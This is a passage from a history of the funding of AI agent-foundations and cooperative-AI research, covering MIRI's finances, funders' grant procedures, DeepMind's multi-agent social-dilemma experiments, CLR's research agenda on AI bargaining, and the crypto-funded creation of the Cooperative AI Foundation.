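MIRI (2019) planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the search for new foundations had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as MIRI's main effort. Progress had been too slow given how soon they thought AGI might come. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, chosen too hard a problem, or started from a flawed theory. Some staff were leaving, some were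 trying to rescue the project, and others were moving to new experiments.

MIRI had not released the technical details of its new programme, so outsiders could not test the work publicly or help decide between those three explanations. In 2016, reviewers had at least been able to question MIRI's proofs, and MIRI had been able to respond.

Agent foundations research continued, partly in public. MIRI considered two frameworks its most interesting public work of 2020. One was Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames. The usual model of an agent assumes a fixed boundary between the agent and the world, with observations coming in through one channel and actions going out through another. A Cartesian frame is essentially a table. Each row is something the agent might do, each column is something the rest of the world might do, and each cell gives the outcome. Different tables can describe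 the same situation, depending on where someone draws the boundary between agent and world. For example, an economist could treat either a whole company or one of its employees as the agent, and the theory describes how the two resulting tables are related.

The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. Standard theories of learning usually assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is true. An agent that is part of a much larger world cannot meet this assumption, because a complete description of the world would not fit inside the agent. Infra-Bayesianism allows hypotheses that describe only part of what happens. For instance, an agent might learn that every second digit in a sequence is 0 while having no theory about the others. It then chooses the action with the best guaranteed result, whatever the other digits turn out to be.

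Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, listed a new argument against causal decision theory among his highlights of the year and considered it a fairly large result. So the institute was still producing work in all the main areas of agent foundations, including the decision theory that matters most to cooperation research.

In a comment under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee who was not speaking for MIRI called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" and thought that a "research push of 2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Those dates don't fit the programme that began in 2017, so the employee may have meant a later project.

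### How much stayed with agent foundations

There is no public figure for the share of MIRI's staff or spending that stayed with agent foundations. MIRI called the 2017 directions its "largest focus" over the previous few years and mentioned many other research programmes alongside them. If another programme was the largest, agent foundations had less than half of the research effort, but its share could have been anything from 45% to 10%.

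The tax returns do not show how MIRI divided its research among agendas. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its return for 2024, lists research as a single programme, separate from outreach. Publications are a worse guide, because MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of the whole. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), an independent survey for donors, described MIRI as an institute focused on mathematics that academics were unlikely to produce. That fairly described MIRI's public work, but a donor who relied on it might have thought that a gift would mainly pay for mathematics.

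### Open Philanthropy's committee

Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder, increased its support during this period. In February 2019 it gave MIRI $2,652,500 over two years for general support, a figure that includes money added that November. In February 2020 it gave another $7,703,750 over two years, also for general support, which MIRI (2020) described as its largest grant to date. The new grant and the roughly $1.06 million still to come from the 2019 grant provided $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of the budget MIRI expected for 2020 and 2021.

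Including the 2016 and 2017 grants, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $14,606,250 in general support. It also gave MIRI a restricted grant of $150,000 for stipends to programmers who wanted to retrain for work on AI safety, bringing the total to $14,756,250. That total agrees with the EA Forum's figure of over $14.7 million, and this agreement suggests that the November 2019 money is counted once.

The 2020 grant is easy to count twice because Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's giving, also lists it, as $6,243,750. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, was to provide the remaining $1.46 million. Open Philanthropy later decided against its partnership with Delo, but other funders supplied his part, so MIRI received the same amount.

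Neither grant came with a published assessment of MIRI's research like the one from 2016. Open Philanthropy wrote each time that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, but it had changed how it decided the amounts. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of its staff and trusted outside advisors who knew the organisations. The members read the applicants' submissions and discussed, among other things, how much more money each applicant could use. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget between the applicants, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals.

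Open Philanthropy chose to average members' proposed amounts, rather than use a majority vote or consensus, because it wanted to leave room for individual judgement. If three members proposed $6 million, $3 million and nothing for MIRI, it would get $3 million. The member who proposed nothing would lower the amount but could not veto the grant, and the member who proposed $6 million would not have to persuade the others. But the average doesn't show the members' reasons. The first might have admired logical induction and the second might have valued MIRI's workshops for computer scientists, and the grant would be the same if their reasons were swapped.

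The two grants, about $10.4 million in total, are poor evidence that Open Philanthropy had changed its mind about agent foundations, which it had judged in 2016 to have little potential. It acknowledged that under the new procedure it had struggled to decide how much each organisation should get and to provide enough oversight, and it thought individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated. It discontinued the committee in February 2022.

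### MIRI's accounts

MIRI's income grew much faster after 2015 than before. The amounts below are in millions of dollars. Figures for income, spending and net assets come from filings that ProPublica has collected, and figures for gifts come from announcements by MIRI and its donors.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end | Largest known gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 3.10 | Open Philanthropy 0.5; Blake Borgeson 0.3 |
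| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 | Open Philanthropy, 3.75 over three years; anonymous investor 1.01 |
| 2018 | 5.71 | 3.66 | 8.91 | Open Philanthropy, continuing the 2017 grant |
| 2019 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.62 | Open Philanthropy, 2.65 over two years |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 | Open Philanthropy 4.38; SFF 0.90 |
| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 | Anonymous investor 15.59; Vitalik Buterin 4.38; Open Philanthropy about 4.38 |
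| 2022 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 | None known; all contributions 1.60 |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 6.88 | 19.66 | None known; all contributions 1.20 |

MIRI's spending more than tripled between 2017 and 2020. Much of the increase went to salaries for executives and other staff, which rose from about $1.2 million to $4.1 million. Some of the 2020 spending was unrelated to research, because MIRI paid to move staff out of Berkeley and take other precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

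Smaller donors became less important. MIRI reported that its winter 2018 fundraiser brought in $946,981 from 345 donors, short of its upper target of $1.2 million. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that the next one raised $601,120 from more than 250 donors. The fall is consistent with Soares's prediction that secrecy would make it harder to raise money. But MIRI announced the policy four days before the 2018 fundraiser, so donors knew about it in both years.

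MIRI's exceptional income in 2021 came from cryptocurrency. That May, MIRI announced two gifts in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). An anonymous investor gave 3,001 MKR, a token used to govern a lending project on the Ethereum network, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave 1,050 ether, the network's currency, worth $4,378,159. MIRI could spend no more than $2.5 million of the anonymous gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. MIRI mentioned no restrictions on what the money could be used for.

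MIRI's pages give different years for the anonymous investor's earlier gift. The announcement dates a gift of $1.01 million in ether to 2017, and the table uses that year. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* dates the same person's gifts to 2018 and 2021, and lists a different anonymous investor for 2017.

MIRI's income was highest in 2021, when the two gifts were together worth almost three times what it spent that year. They arrived five months after Soares announced that MIRI's main research project had largely failed, and MIRI did not expand any of its research that year. It spent less in 2021 than in 2020, and less again in 2022, so most of the cryptocurrency money went into reserves at first. MIRI (2024) explained that it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019 because of the support it received in 2020 and 2021 and because it had scaled back its research.

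### How SFF and the LTFF decide

Two other funders of MIRI handle disagreement very differently. SFF asks several recommenders to estimate, for each applicant, how much good another dollar would do and how quickly that value falls as the applicant gets more money. An algorithm called the S-process then simulates the recommenders taking turns to give away small sums, with each recommender giving to the applicant they think would do the most good with the next dollar. The recommenders can discuss the results and revise their estimates. The funders, mainly Tallinn, decide how much to rely on each recommender and make the final choice.

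As a simple example, suppose Tallinn has $400,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. They take turns to give $100,000 to either a theory group or a training programme. Their estimates of the value of each successive $100,000 are:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on the theory group | 10 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Ana on the training programme | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
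| Ben on the theory group | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on the training programme | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Ana gives first to the theory group, which she values at 10. Ben gives to the training programme, which he values at 9. On her second turn, Ana would have preferred to give the training programme its first $100,000, which she values at 8, but Ben has already done so. A second $100,000 there is worth only 5 to her, so she gives to the theory group again, which she values at 7. Ben gives to the training programme again, and each applicant ends up with $200,000.

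Open Philanthropy's committee would have reached a different result from the same opinions. On her own, Ana would have split the $400,000 equally between the two applicants, while Ben would have given it all to the training programme. Averaging their choices gives the theory group $100,000, half of what it gets from the S-process. The theory group gets more under the S-process because Ana can leave the training programme to Ben. An applicant with one strong supporter can therefore do well even if everyone else is indifferent, which should help a specialised subject like agent foundations.

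The LTFF's managers vote on individual applications. Typically one manager investigates an application and makes a recommendation, then colleagues score it, in later rounds from −5 to +5. The fund makes the grant if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 2.5. Scores of 4, 3 and 1 average 2.7, so the applicant is funded. If the third manager thinks the project would do harm and scores it −2 instead, the average falls to 1.7 and the application fails. A single opponent can thus stop a grant in a way that Ben could not. But the managers can also consider one person's plan for a few months of research, a request too small for a committee that divides millions between institutions.

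MIRI received money from both funds in 2020. SFF awarded it $563,000 late that year to support its research. MIRI put SFF's support for the whole year at $903,000, which appears to include that award and would leave $340,000 from earlier in the year. The EA Forum's total of nearly $900,000 from SFF up to July 2022 supports this reading, because if the award were separate, SFF's support for 2020 alone would be almost $1.5 million.

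The LTFF gave MIRI $100,000 in the spring of 2020. That is less than a sixth of the at least $670,000 that MIRI had received from Effective Altruism Funds by July 2022. MIRI announced the grant together with $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on risks to human survival. MIRI had expected $600,000 from the charity, so it had to lower its estimate of its reserves.

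Grants to individuals are harder to classify. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) round paid $488,350 to 13 recipients. Tushant Jha received $40,000 to work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and long-term strategy, and to learn new skills for a change of career. Some or none of that work may have been agent foundations. Sofia Jativa Vega received $7,700 to develop a project on inferring people's mental models from their behaviour, which is close to the theory of agents but not clearly part of it. The fund's short descriptions of its grants are not enough to calculate a reliable total for independent researchers in agent foundations. The grants were small by MIRI's standards, but $40,000 can pay for much of one person's year and, unlike general support for an institute, it funds a specific person's research.

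### More money for MIRI, an unknown amount for theory

MIRI spent more than four times as much in 2020 as in 2016. Whether funding for agent foundations grew or shrank depends on its share of the budget, which is unknown. Just under half of the 2020 budget would be up to $3.9 million, more than twice MIRI's total spending in 2016. A tenth would be less than $800,000, probably less than agent foundations received before the expansion began. Either share is consistent with everything MIRI has said about its priorities.

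Using an average share would also overstate how much the new grants helped theory. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI's financial success let it pursue new directions "in addition to the old". By his account, MIRI would have kept its theorists without the new grants, and most of each extra dollar went to the engineering programme. A donor who gave $1 million in 2019 because of MIRI's work on logical induction may have mainly funded Haskell programmers whose work nobody outside MIRI has seen.

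## DeepMind and the Center on Long-Term Risk before cooperative AI had its own funder, 2013–2021

DeepMind paid its cooperation researchers as staff, so they did not need to persuade donors. While MIRI was raising its largest gifts, Joel Leibo, Thore Graepel, Edward Hughes and their colleagues at DeepMind studied how learning programs come to share with, fight or exploit one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), called the Foundational Research Institute for most of this period, was funded by donations and came to similar questions through its concern about extreme suffering.

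### Apples and wolves

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind argued that real conflicts unfold over time, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates or defects in a single move. A crew that overfishes a shared lake, for example, does so over many days and has to know how to fish. The team therefore built video games in which a program must learn cooperation and defection as whole patterns of behaviour.

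They began with the usual definition of a social dilemma. Let R be each player's payoff when both cooperate and P the payoff when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and players have at least one of two motives to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives. In the version Critch used, R is 2, P is 1, T is 3 and S is 0. A longer game is a sequential social dilemma if some pair of cooperative and defecting strategies produces payoffs that meet the same conditions.

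Gathering is a two-player game on a grid. A player scores 1 point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed delay. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition until the other player returns.

Each player was a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Like the naive learners in the LOLA paper, it did not account for the other player's learning.

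Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a player stayed out after being hit. After 40 million steps of training, the programs fired more often when apples were scarcer or a hit removed the rival for longer. The team then matched peaceful programs from the rich environments against aggressive ones from the poor ones and used the average scores as R, P, S and T. When the scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Two aggressive players removed each other in turn, so each had some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never had the apples to itself.

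In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are that close. The wolves hunted together more when the team raised the bonus for joint captures or widened the distance. They did this either by meeting first and then hunting as a pair, or by finding the prey and waiting for the other wolf.

Larger neural networks fought more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack. The team's explanation is that hitting a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. In both games, the larger networks were better at learning the harder behaviour. A payoff table would not show this difference, because both games can produce a prisoner's dilemma. The result gives reason to doubt that more capable AI will automatically be more cooperative, although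 these networks were tiny, with two layers of 32 units in the standard version.

Programs that gave more weight to future rewards also defected more readily in both games. In Gathering, this was probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. Theorists of repeated games usually expect patient players to cooperate more, since they have more to lose from retaliation.

The team wanted to describe what happens when programs learn in a particular way, and suggested using such games to study how societies manage shared resources. They did not present the work as research on AI risk.

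### Melting Pot

Programs that learn together may cooperate well only with each other. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests for how programs behave towards programs they haven't trained with. Leibo and colleagues thought the field had no widely accepted benchmark, which made it hard to compare learning methods.

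Each Melting Pot test combines a "substrate", which is the game's map, objects and rules, with a "background population" of bots that DeepMind trained beforehand. Researchers can train their own programs on the substrate for as long as they like, but the programs meet the bots only in the test and cannot learn while it is running. The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 tests, with two to sixteen players per game. Creating a test for a single-player program can take as much work as designing a new computer game, but DeepMind could make another test by training different bots for an existing game.

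In one of the games, Clean Up, players earn rewards by eating berries. The berries stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, but cleaning it earns nothing, so each player has an incentive to leave the cleaning to others. One of DeepMind's bots cleans only when other players are cleaning. Some tests place a program in a large group of bots, where it has to adapt to their conventions. Others add a few bots to a large group of programs to check whether the programs keep cooperating. Some tests use only copies of one program, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

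Leibo and colleagues tried three learning methods, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version in which the players shared their rewards during training. The prosocial programs did worse overall. They had trained only with partners that were also rewarded for the joint score, so they had not learned to cope with the defectors that exploited them in the tests. But in Clean Up, only the prosocial programs did significantly better than players that moved at random. No program of either kind learned to play the two games in which players cook together.

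The main score counts only the rewards of the programs under test. A program that exploits strangers can therefore score higher than one that helps them, even though the test is meant to measure cooperation. The DeepMind team recognised this problem and suggested measuring the bots' rewards as well. The bots' average reward was usually higher when they played with prosocial programs. The team cited MIRI's 2014 research agenda when discussing these side effects, so it knew of agent foundations and saw some connection with its own work.

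### DeepMind's staff and costs

Neither the 2017 paper nor the Melting Pot paper gives the group's size or budget, but the author lists are a rough guide to its size. Five people at DeepMind wrote the 2017 paper, seven helped to write *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* in 2020, and nine wrote the Melting Pot paper with a colleague from Google Brain, another of Google's AI laboratories. The lists include 17 different people from DeepMind, and only Leibo and Graepel appear on all three. Some of the 17 may have spent a few weeks on the subject and others several years, so multiplying 17 by a typical salary would not give a sound estimate of the budget. The 2017 paper also thanks three people for software engineering, which a small charity or university group would often have to raise money for.

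The Melting Pot experiments also required a lot of computing. The selfish versions of the three methods alone needed 63 training runs, one for each method on each substrate. Every program trained for a billion steps, 25 times as many as in the Gathering experiment. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) later wrote in *SocialJax* that training programs in the older environments takes substantial computing power. Their team, which included Leibo but mostly worked at universities, built a faster set of social dilemmas. DeepMind released Melting Pot free of charge, but in 2021 a university group without a large computing budget would have struggled to repeat all of DeepMind's experiments.

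### From suffering to bargaining

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) started in July 2013 with volunteers and no expenses. CLR's *Transparency* lists $28,422 in spending for 2014, less than MIRI spent in an average week of 2015. CLR was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, until the end of 2021, when its work moved to an independent British charity.

The Center on Long-Term Risk became interested in bargaining because of its concern with suffering. Its reasoning was roughly that an AI system indifferent to people might kill them because they are in its way, but would have little reason to make them suffer. A system that wants a concession from someone who cares about suffering could gain by threatening to cause it, and might carry out the threat to make its next one believable. The harm could be very large if both sides are powerful. An organisation that puts unusual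 weight on preventing suffering should therefore want to know why threats and bargaining between AI systems might go wrong, even if it thinks other AI disasters are more likely.

Jesse Clifton turned this concern into a research agenda for CLR in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The agenda covered catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems, or between people who use them, including wars, coercion and long-running social dilemmas. Clifton defined a social dilemma by the same conditions as the DeepMind team, which both took from a 2002 paper by the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache. He also cited the 2017 DeepMind paper and LOLA as signs that machine learning researchers were becoming interested in cooperation.

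Much of the agenda comes from the study of war. War is costly, so two rational countries should usually both prefer some settlement to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why they might fight anyway: they cannot commit to a settlement, they have private information about their strength and a reason to lie about it, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over.

Clifton uses an example from another political scientist, Robert Powell, to argue that the third reason is weak. Suppose two countries both want a territory worth 100 to each of them. The first would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. Fighting is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 40 − 20 = 20 to the second. If both trust a computer simulation of the war, they can let one random run decide who gets the territory. The first country's expected payoff is then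 60 and the second's is 40, so each is better off by 20. But this works only if the loser hands over the territory and both sides agree on the odds, so commitment and private information are the harder problems. Each has its own section in the agenda.

AI could change both of them. AI systems may be able to inspect each other's workings, as in the game between programs that read each other's code, or rewrite themselves so that they have to keep a promise. These abilities could also make matters worse. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to give way, so both have a reason to do it first, and they crash if both do it at once. Clifton worried that AI systems might similarly race to commit themselves to threats. Watching each other might help them avoid committing at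 the same time, but it also gives each a stronger reason to commit, because a commitment can only influence the other system if that system can see it.

One proposal Clifton wanted to develop was surrogate goals, Tobias Baumann's idea for making threats less harmful. Suppose an AI system's owner cares about her family's safety. She gives the system an extra goal, such as preventing anyone from displaying a meaningless number, and it responds to threats against that goal just as it would to threats against her family. A blackmailer can then get as much by threatening to display the number, and nobody is hurt if he carries out the threat. It is difficult, however, to convince him that the system really has the extra goal.

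There is also an argument that conflict of this kind may never arise, because one AI system, or one group controlling such systems, could become dominant and have no equal to fight. Clifton accepted that a single dominant power looks safer at first sight, at least with respect to conflict. But he doubted the question was so simple, because scholars of international relations disagree about which distributions of power are safest, and he made it a subject for further research.

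The last section of the agenda covers decision theory for agents with limited computing power, and whether an agent should take account of connections between its choice and an outcome that the choice does not cause. Both are topics in agent foundations, so in early 2020 CLR treated agent foundations as part of the study of cooperation, and a general grant to CLR could have paid for work on either.

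### Who paid for CLR

An older version of *Transparency*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), lists individual supporters who had pledged part of their income to charity first among CLR's major sources of funding. It also names Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Community Foundation for Ireland. The October 2026 version adds Macroscopic Ventures, formerly CERR, but does not give a start date for its support. CERR may have begun funding CLR before or after it provided the money for the Cooperative AI Foundation in 2021.

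Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Foundation* records a grant of $1 million over two years to CLR's parent charity in July 2019. The grant supported "some aspects of its research and general operations", so CLR's researchers received at most $1 million from it. The annual amount, $500,000, was the same as MIRI's first grant in 2016, and Open Philanthropy again had mixed feelings about the recipient. It shared the charity's aim of preventing suffering but thought that work on speculative risks could do harm unless people communicated about it carefully. Open Philanthropy made the grant through its programme for building the effective altruism community and did not describe it as a grant for AI research.

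A major purpose of the grant was to encourage the foundation and similar grantees to put more emphasis on goals that people with different values share. Research on preventing conflict between AI systems fits this well, since almost everyone would lose from such a conflict. Although Clifton's agenda appeared six months after the award, CLR's parent charity had chosen the subject before the grant. *Our plans for 2019*, which Torges and Vollmer published in December 2018, already listed decision theory and bargaining related to AI among the charity's research areas. The grant may have affected how CLR presented its work, and it probably helped CLR do more of it.

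Open Philanthropy's Nick Beckstead, who had organised the review of MIRI and was one of this grant's two investigators, also wrote guidelines on how to discuss the long-term future. A discussion under *Effective Altruism Foundation Plans for 2020* compares them with the foundation's own. The foundation encouraged writers who focused on suffering to include some of the best arguments against their position, and Beckstead encouraged other writers to discuss the practical concerns of people with that focus. A funder and a grantee could thus work together closely on tone, though it is unclear whether the guidelines were connected to the grant.

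The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,218,000 from Jaan Tallinn for general support of CLR, the second-largest grant in that round. Effective Altruism Foundation, Inc. received the money on CLR's behalf. The EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* puts SFF's total support at over $1.2 million by June 2022, which is probably this one grant, although the entry cites SFF's announcement for the first half of 2021. The money arrived more than a year and a half after Clifton's agenda, so it cannot explain why CLR took up cooperation. At least one of SFF's six recommenders probably valued CLR highly, since the S-process favours applicants with a strong supporter.

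The total of these grants is not CLR's budget for research on cooperation, because CLR also worked on other subjects and the amounts from individual donors are missing. The parent charity's income would be a poor substitute, because the charity also raised several million dollars a year for other charities.

### Open Problems in Cooperative AI

Dafoe and colleagues finished a first draft of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* in August 2019, five months before CLR published Clifton's agenda. They completed the paper in December 2020 for a workshop on cooperative AI at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. At Oxford, Dafoe worked in the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute. The seven DeepMind authors were Hughes, Leibo, Graepel, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee and Kate Larson, who was also at the University of Waterloo.

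None of the eight people who wrote the paper worked at CLR, but its subject overlapped with CLR's research. Dafoe was one link between the two. Clifton had written that CLR's interest in AI strategy overlapped with Dafoe's earlier AI governance research agenda, though CLR was more concerned with failures of cooperation.

The paper illustrates its four topics with self-driving cars:

| Topic | What it covers | Example |
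|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Other agents' beliefs, goals and abilities | Does a pedestrian looking at a phone know that the car is there? |
| Communication | Shared language, and ways to overcome mistrust and deception | Can a car tell those behind it that it is waiting for a parked car to leave? |
| Commitment | Ways to make promises believable | A driver will make room for a car changing lanes only if it promises to keep moving. |
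| Institutions | Norms, laws and other rules that support cooperation | What charge for using busy roads would leave people best off? |

Commitment is the topic closest to CLR's work. Suppose a driver is waiting for a parking space and blocking the cars behind her. She would let them pass if she could be sure that none of them would take the space, and everyone would be better off. But the other drivers can't make that promise believable, so they all wait. The paper considers remedies including reputation, contracts, special hardware and handing the decision to someone else. It applies the same reasoning to pandemics, when governments that have agreed to share medical supplies face great pressure to keep them.

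Coercion was one of the main dangers in CLR's agenda, but Dafoe and colleagues treated it as a possible side effect of research that they expected to be mostly beneficial. A program that learns to make believable promises may also learn to make believable threats. They gave much more attention to the gains from cooperation in traffic, trade and public health, and between advanced AI systems. That made the subject easier to explain to machine learning researchers, most of whom had no particular interest in extreme suffering.

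Dafoe and colleagues chose the name "cooperative AI" because, they argued, it describes what the research is for, while names such as "multi-agent AI" and "game theory" describe a method. A stated social purpose also made the field easier for a funder to adopt. The Centre for the Governance of AI describes their paper as the inspiration for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which CERR endowed in 2021.

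### Which of this work needed donors

DeepMind's experiments did not need philanthropy because the company had been paying for them for years before the foundation existed. DeepMind built the Melting Pot test suite and released it for free, and the foundation later paid for a contest based on it.

CLR needed donors because no company was paying people to study blackmail between future AI systems, and universities were unlikely to create posts for it, even though Clifton drew heavily on academic research about war. Without gifts, CLR would have had to rely on volunteers again. It is harder to say what Dafoe's contribution to the 2020 paper depended on. His centre received philanthropic money, but the $591,000 that SFF recommended for it in 2021, in the same round as CLR's grant, came after the paper.

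Universities had supported related research for much longer than either DeepMind or CLR. Dafoe and colleagues trace work on multi-agent systems back to the 1970s, and note that Sarit Kraus argued in 1997 for more attention to situations where interests partly conflict. Research on cooperation between machines therefore already existed when donors began funding it. Before 2021 they mainly paid for the part that dealt with threats and catastrophic conflict, and they kept that part in an organisation separate from DeepMind. Clifton, Hughes and Leibo all later co-wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which the Cooperative AI Foundation published.

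## The $15 million commitment that created the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Carnegie Mellon lab, 2021–2022

Cooperative AI got its own funder in May 2021, when the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), now called Macroscopic Ventures, committed $15 million to start the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). That September, CERR committed another $3 million to a new lab at Carnegie Mellon University. Together, the commitments exceed what MIRI spent in 2020 and 2021, although the recipients would spend the money over several years.

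### Wages paid in tokens

Most of CERR's money came from cryptocurrency. Ruairi Donnelly, who co-founded the charity in 2019, was one of the first employees of the trading firm Alameda Research. He became chief of staff at FTX, a closely tied cryptocurrency exchange, when it opened that year. FTX issued its own token, FTT, and let early employees buy it for 5 cents a few weeks before the public could buy it for $1. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, a summary of reporting by WSJ Pro Bankruptcy, Donnelly asked FTX to exchange $562,000 of his salary for about 11.2 million FTT, and FTX sent the tokens to CERR as a grant at his request.

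Those tokens were worth about $11.2 million on the first day of public trading, twenty times the salary Donnelly had given up. CERR sold some of them in 2019 and 2020, while he still worked at FTX. CryptoPotato, citing the same newspaper, attributes most of the charity's wealth to this first transfer.

It is less clear how much CERR made. According to CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds*, the charity sold the tokens for $1 each and made $150 million, but 11.2 million tokens at that price would bring in only $11.2 million. CERR would have needed an average price of more than $13 to make $150 million. It may have sold many tokens later at higher prices, or the $150 million may measure something else. CryptoSlate also reports that $30 million of the charity's money was stuck in an account at FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022.

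Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, argued that the tokens had never belonged to FTX because they replaced wages the company owed Donnelly. In *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, a notice from his law firm, Mintz, Halperin added that nobody had accused Donnelly of misconduct.

The EA Forum's edit history preserves several estimates of CERR's wealth. The last column compares each with the $15 million commitment.

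| Date | CERR's estimated equity or assets | $15 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | $45 million | 33% |
| Late May 2021 | $350 million | 4% |
| September 2021 | $550 million | 3% |
| July 2022 | $200 million | 7.5% |

CERR could hardly have promised a third of its equity to one new charity in late 2020, but by the end of May 2021 it was almost eight times richer, which helps to explain the size of the commitment. In both 2021 estimates, CERR could not quickly turn most of its assets into cash, so a promise to pay over several years suited it better than a single large payment would have.

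MIRI's $15.6 million gift from an anonymous investor, announced in the same month, was about the same size as CERR's commitment. But the gift did not lead MIRI to expand its research, while CERR's money created a new grantmaker. The amounts alone cannot explain why the two lines of research developed so differently after 2021.

### The people behind CERR

OnlineInfo.ch's *Macroscopic Ventures*, an unofficial copy of Swiss company records, lists Donnelly as the association's president, David Althaus as vice-president and Jonas Vollmer as a board member. The 2018 research plans that Vollmer co-wrote for the parent charity of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) already covered bargaining related to AI. Althaus and Tobias Baumann, who had proposed surrogate goals, co-wrote a 2020 essay on dangerous political leaders.

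The records don't date these positions, so Vollmer and Althaus may have joined the board after 2021. But the EA Forum's estimate of CERR's equity in late 2020 comes from CLR's annual review, so CLR's staff knew something about CERR's finances before the commitment. CERR probably got its interest in conflict between AI systems from the same circle of people as CLR, not from DeepMind's experiments.

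The association's legal purpose is to improve future generations' quality of life, mainly by supporting research on the risks of technology. It lists artificial intelligence, decision theory, game theory, moral philosophy, population ethics and research on peace and conflict as especially relevant, and also allows work on animal suffering. CERR could therefore have funded much agent foundations research without changing its rules.

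CERR changed its name to Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and had become Macroscopic Ventures by 2025. In December 2023, the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* still listed decision theory and game theory among the fields in which the charity made grants. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, last edited in April 2026, lists different priorities: preventing conflict (for example, through cooperative AI), preventing malevolent or fanatical people from misusing AI, and improving the welfare of AI systems. It no longer mentions decision theory, although that remains in the charity's legal purpose. The change may reflect new priorities or only a different editor's summary.

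### Shares in Anthropic and larger grants

CERR also invested in Anthropic, the AI company that Dario Amodei founded in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. According to the EA Forum, Jaan Tallinn led the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, led the second, which raised $580 million. CERR took part in both, but the size of its stake is not public.

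Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, invested in the first round as well. So did Eric Schmidt, whose Schmidt Sciences would join CAIF's funding call in 2026. Several funders of agent foundations and cooperative AI thus got some of their money from people who owned shares in Anthropic. This shared financial interest does not show that they coordinated their grants.

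Macroscopic Ventures gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum. Its profile on Idealist, a nonprofit jobs site, mentions a staff of 14 and up to $100 million a year in grants and investments, which is compatible with the EA Forum's figure. Granted AI, a commercial directory, puts Macroscopic's 2024 grants at about $10 million but doesn't name a source. If that is correct, Macroscopic's grants roughly tripled in a year.

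Macroscopic expected to spend considerably more in the coming years. This might be because its Anthropic shares have risen in value, if it still owns them. None of these totals shows how much went to cooperative AI. The EA Forum's examples of past grantees include CAIF and CLR, but also the Institute for Law and AI and a New York University programme on the ethics of nonhuman minds.

### A charity with five prospective trustees

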